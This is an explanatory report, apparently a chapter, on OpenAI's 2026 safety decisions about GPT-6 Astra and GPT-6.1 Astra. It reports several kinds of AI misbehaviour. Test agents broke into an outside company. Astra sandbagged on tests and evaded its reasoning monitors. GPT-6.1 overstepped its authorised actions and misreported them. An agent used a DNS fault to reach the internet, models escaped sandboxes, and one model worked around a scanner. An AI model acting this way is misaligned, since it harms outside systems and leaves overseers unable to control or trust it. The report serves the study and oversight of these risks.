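The intrusion also exposed a gap in the framework, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. The system mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The framework's rules for High models took effect at release, so they did not cover the test in which the agents did the damage.

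Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar, and Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during an evaluation.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned training run for longer and extended automatic monitoring to more of its research. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

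The evidence that the finding caused these changes is convincing, since OpenAI cited it and the pause delayed products the company wanted to sell. Public pressure may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned. The company published its full technical report on 26 August, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

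### GPT-6 Astra

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

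The framework saved more time on the decision than on the safeguards. OpenAI had known since 2023 that a model might one day reach Critical, yet on 18 August it was still moving many Astra experiments into environments that met its new security standard. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Anthropic had avoided such a wait with Claude Opus 4 by preparing ASL-3 early, but Astra's abilities required more than ASL-3's narrow protection against weapons-related requests.

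OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had solved every task in ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. While working on them, Astra discovered and used two flaws that no one had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found its own way through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

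Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed the release, strengthened the safeguards and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. About one jailbreak in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and account checks.

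OpenAI also based a test on the July intrusion. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the test closely resembles an incident OpenAI had just spent weeks studying.

Another finding, that the model was harder to monitor than GPT‑5.6 Sol, did not stop Astra's release. Like other recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI uses automatic monitors to check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what it wrote than Sol did and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the monitors did not notice. Astra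 could also sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI gave two reasons for going ahead. The evasion appeared mostly when researchers instructed the model to evade, and in other tests Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. In one of those tests, a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many cases of serious misbehaviour. But if a model can hide poor performance and sabotage from monitors, the fall in flags could partly reflect better hiding. The honeypot results are less open to this objection because they count what the model did. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and needed checks that do not depend on models' written reasoning.

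### Early access for vetted defenders

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme, which vets people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported on launch day that subscribers and developers would get the model "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the advanced hacking abilities for longer, giving them first to a small group of testers and then to a wider group of defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

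On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use but reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had chosen, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). MacRumors names Apple as one of the partners. Access to Mythos is limited because a model that can find serious flaws can also exploit them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's and noted that Mythos had also attracted regulators' attention.

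Both arrangements are forms of gating, but the models are hosted, so approved companies never receive a file they could leak, as happened with LLaMA. OpenAI's approach depends more on its classifiers, because the public uses a model that has the restricted abilities. If someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards, ordinary users could use abilities reserved for vetted users. Anthropic's approach keeps the more dangerous model away from ordinary users, but it also excludes defenders whom Anthropic has not picked.

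OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can repair their systems before attackers get equally strong tools. The window may be very short, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about five months. OpenAI conceded that Astra's safeguards would at first hinder legitimate security work more than it wanted, which delays these repairs for anyone outside the programme.

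Two competitors chose vetted access for similar reasons, so it looks more like a norm than most practices in this field. However, the choice fit their commercial interests as well as safety. Selling a special model to large companies can be good business, and neither company gave up its main product to do it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). On Monday 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

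Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the actions the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported truthfully what it had done. These abilities matter most in a model that works alone for hours with access to someone's files and accounts, because the user may never find out if it oversteps and then hides the fact.

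This is the strongest case of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI made the decision before the public had seen the model, named the tests that it had failed and gave up a launch that was weeks away. But the safety and commercial motives overlap. Business customers do not want software that exceeds its instructions and lies about it, so the behaviour found in the tests could also have made the product fail commercially. OpenAI also had less to lose because it had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two further GPT-6 models the week before. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also placed the decision in the context of a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up.

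The decisions on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 are hard to reduce to a rule. Both models did worse than their predecessors on at least one safety measure, but OpenAI released only one of them. The decisions may have differed because GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mainly when researchers told it to, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's faults appeared while it carried out tasks. As with gpt-oss, OpenAI did not publish what scores would have been good enough for release.

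| Result in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Test agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks and tightened isolation |
| GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity | Delayed the release, added safeguards and restricted advanced hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor | Published the result and released the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authorisation and misreported its actions | Cancelled the release |
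| A training agent reached an outside chatbot | Paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days |

### The September pause and the November rules

The last event in the table took place on 20 September, eight days before the cancellation. An agent training on a search task found a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

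OpenAI now spotted unauthorised internet access within minutes, much faster than in July, when it had needed weeks to understand what had happened. Most of the delay now came in stopping the agent. OpenAI then built Control Room, a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure excludes the time people take to decide, which probably accounted for much of the delay in September. For one kind of event, no human decision is needed, because a job now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

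OpenAI also began to call for safety evidence earlier, during training. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called matching those industries' rigour an aspiration, since each new model may behave in ways that earlier ones did not.

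Before resuming its largest runs, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports that the models found ways to break out of simulated computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Learning this from a deliberate test is better than learning it from another company's security team, but the findings also show that OpenAI's first design was not good enough.

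On 18 November OpenAI brought the new rules together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own good behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
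| Release | Customers and the public | The same good behaviour and classifiers, and investigation of misuse |

If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release. The rules directly address the July intrusion because they cover models OpenAI never intends to release. The complete rules came about four months after the intrusion was disclosed, though OpenAI had applied many of the individual measures since August.

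By November OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. For users, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 therefore amounted to a delay of perhaps two months.

### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

A model may be too dangerous to release but very useful for its developer's own research. The developer can then let only its staff use it. Competition encourages this, since a developer that uses such a model internally can improve faster than one that doesn't use it at all.

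Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but gives much less protection against a model that acts on its own, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Under OpenAI's rules, internal use counts as a large change in risk because the model can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and systems for building its next model. Outsiders also could not test the model themselves, so they would have less chance to find faults.

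Tests and incidents can also lead a company to restrict its own internal use of a model. OpenAI paused internal use of one new model after several incidents, including one in which the model told the user that it was working around a scanner. The company then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome would not be.

### Companies that write their own rules

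The most common criticism of safety frameworks is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the policy. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, scientists mostly welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but several made this objection. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed may not fix the underlying fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable limits set by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

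Both companies have loosened their policies. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version instead required OpenAI to minimise risks "sufficiently". It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly. Under the older wording, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards lowered GPT-6 Astra's risk by two levels, from Critical to Medium.

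In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise in a later version. Critics included this among their complaints when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead. That may be right, but the commitment was meant for exactly that situation.

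Some revisions have extended the rules rather than loosened them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its framework would cover training as well as release, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the existing version was out of date. Companies writing policies in 2023 could hardly have foreseen agents that exchange messages through a software store, and a company that never revised its framework would be testing for the wrong dangers. The remaining objection is that the company alone decides which revisions count as improvements, often while it has a model waiting for release.

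OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. It asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. In September it also said it would work with competitors on voluntary safety standards and argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until such arrangements exist, outside testers can advise the company, but its leadership makes the decision.

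### What the law required by December 2026

By December 2026, neither the EU nor the US required developers to get a general licence before releasing an AI model. Their laws mostly required developers to assess risks, publish their policies and report serious incidents.

In the US, the main duties came from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Federal law contained no comparable duty, and the White House's testing plan of August 2026 was voluntary.

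The EU's AI Act goes further for models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out one way to comply, which includes sending a safety report to the European Commission's AI Office before a model goes on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers an event like the July intrusion.

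These laws give some force to promises that used to be voluntary, since a developer in California now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework, but developers still choose most of the thresholds. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match the legal requirements. According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and covers practices that go beyond the law. The Critical level that delayed GPT-6 Astra comes from the Preparedness Framework. The law can therefore explain why OpenAI publishes so much about its tests, but it explains the delay to GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 less well.
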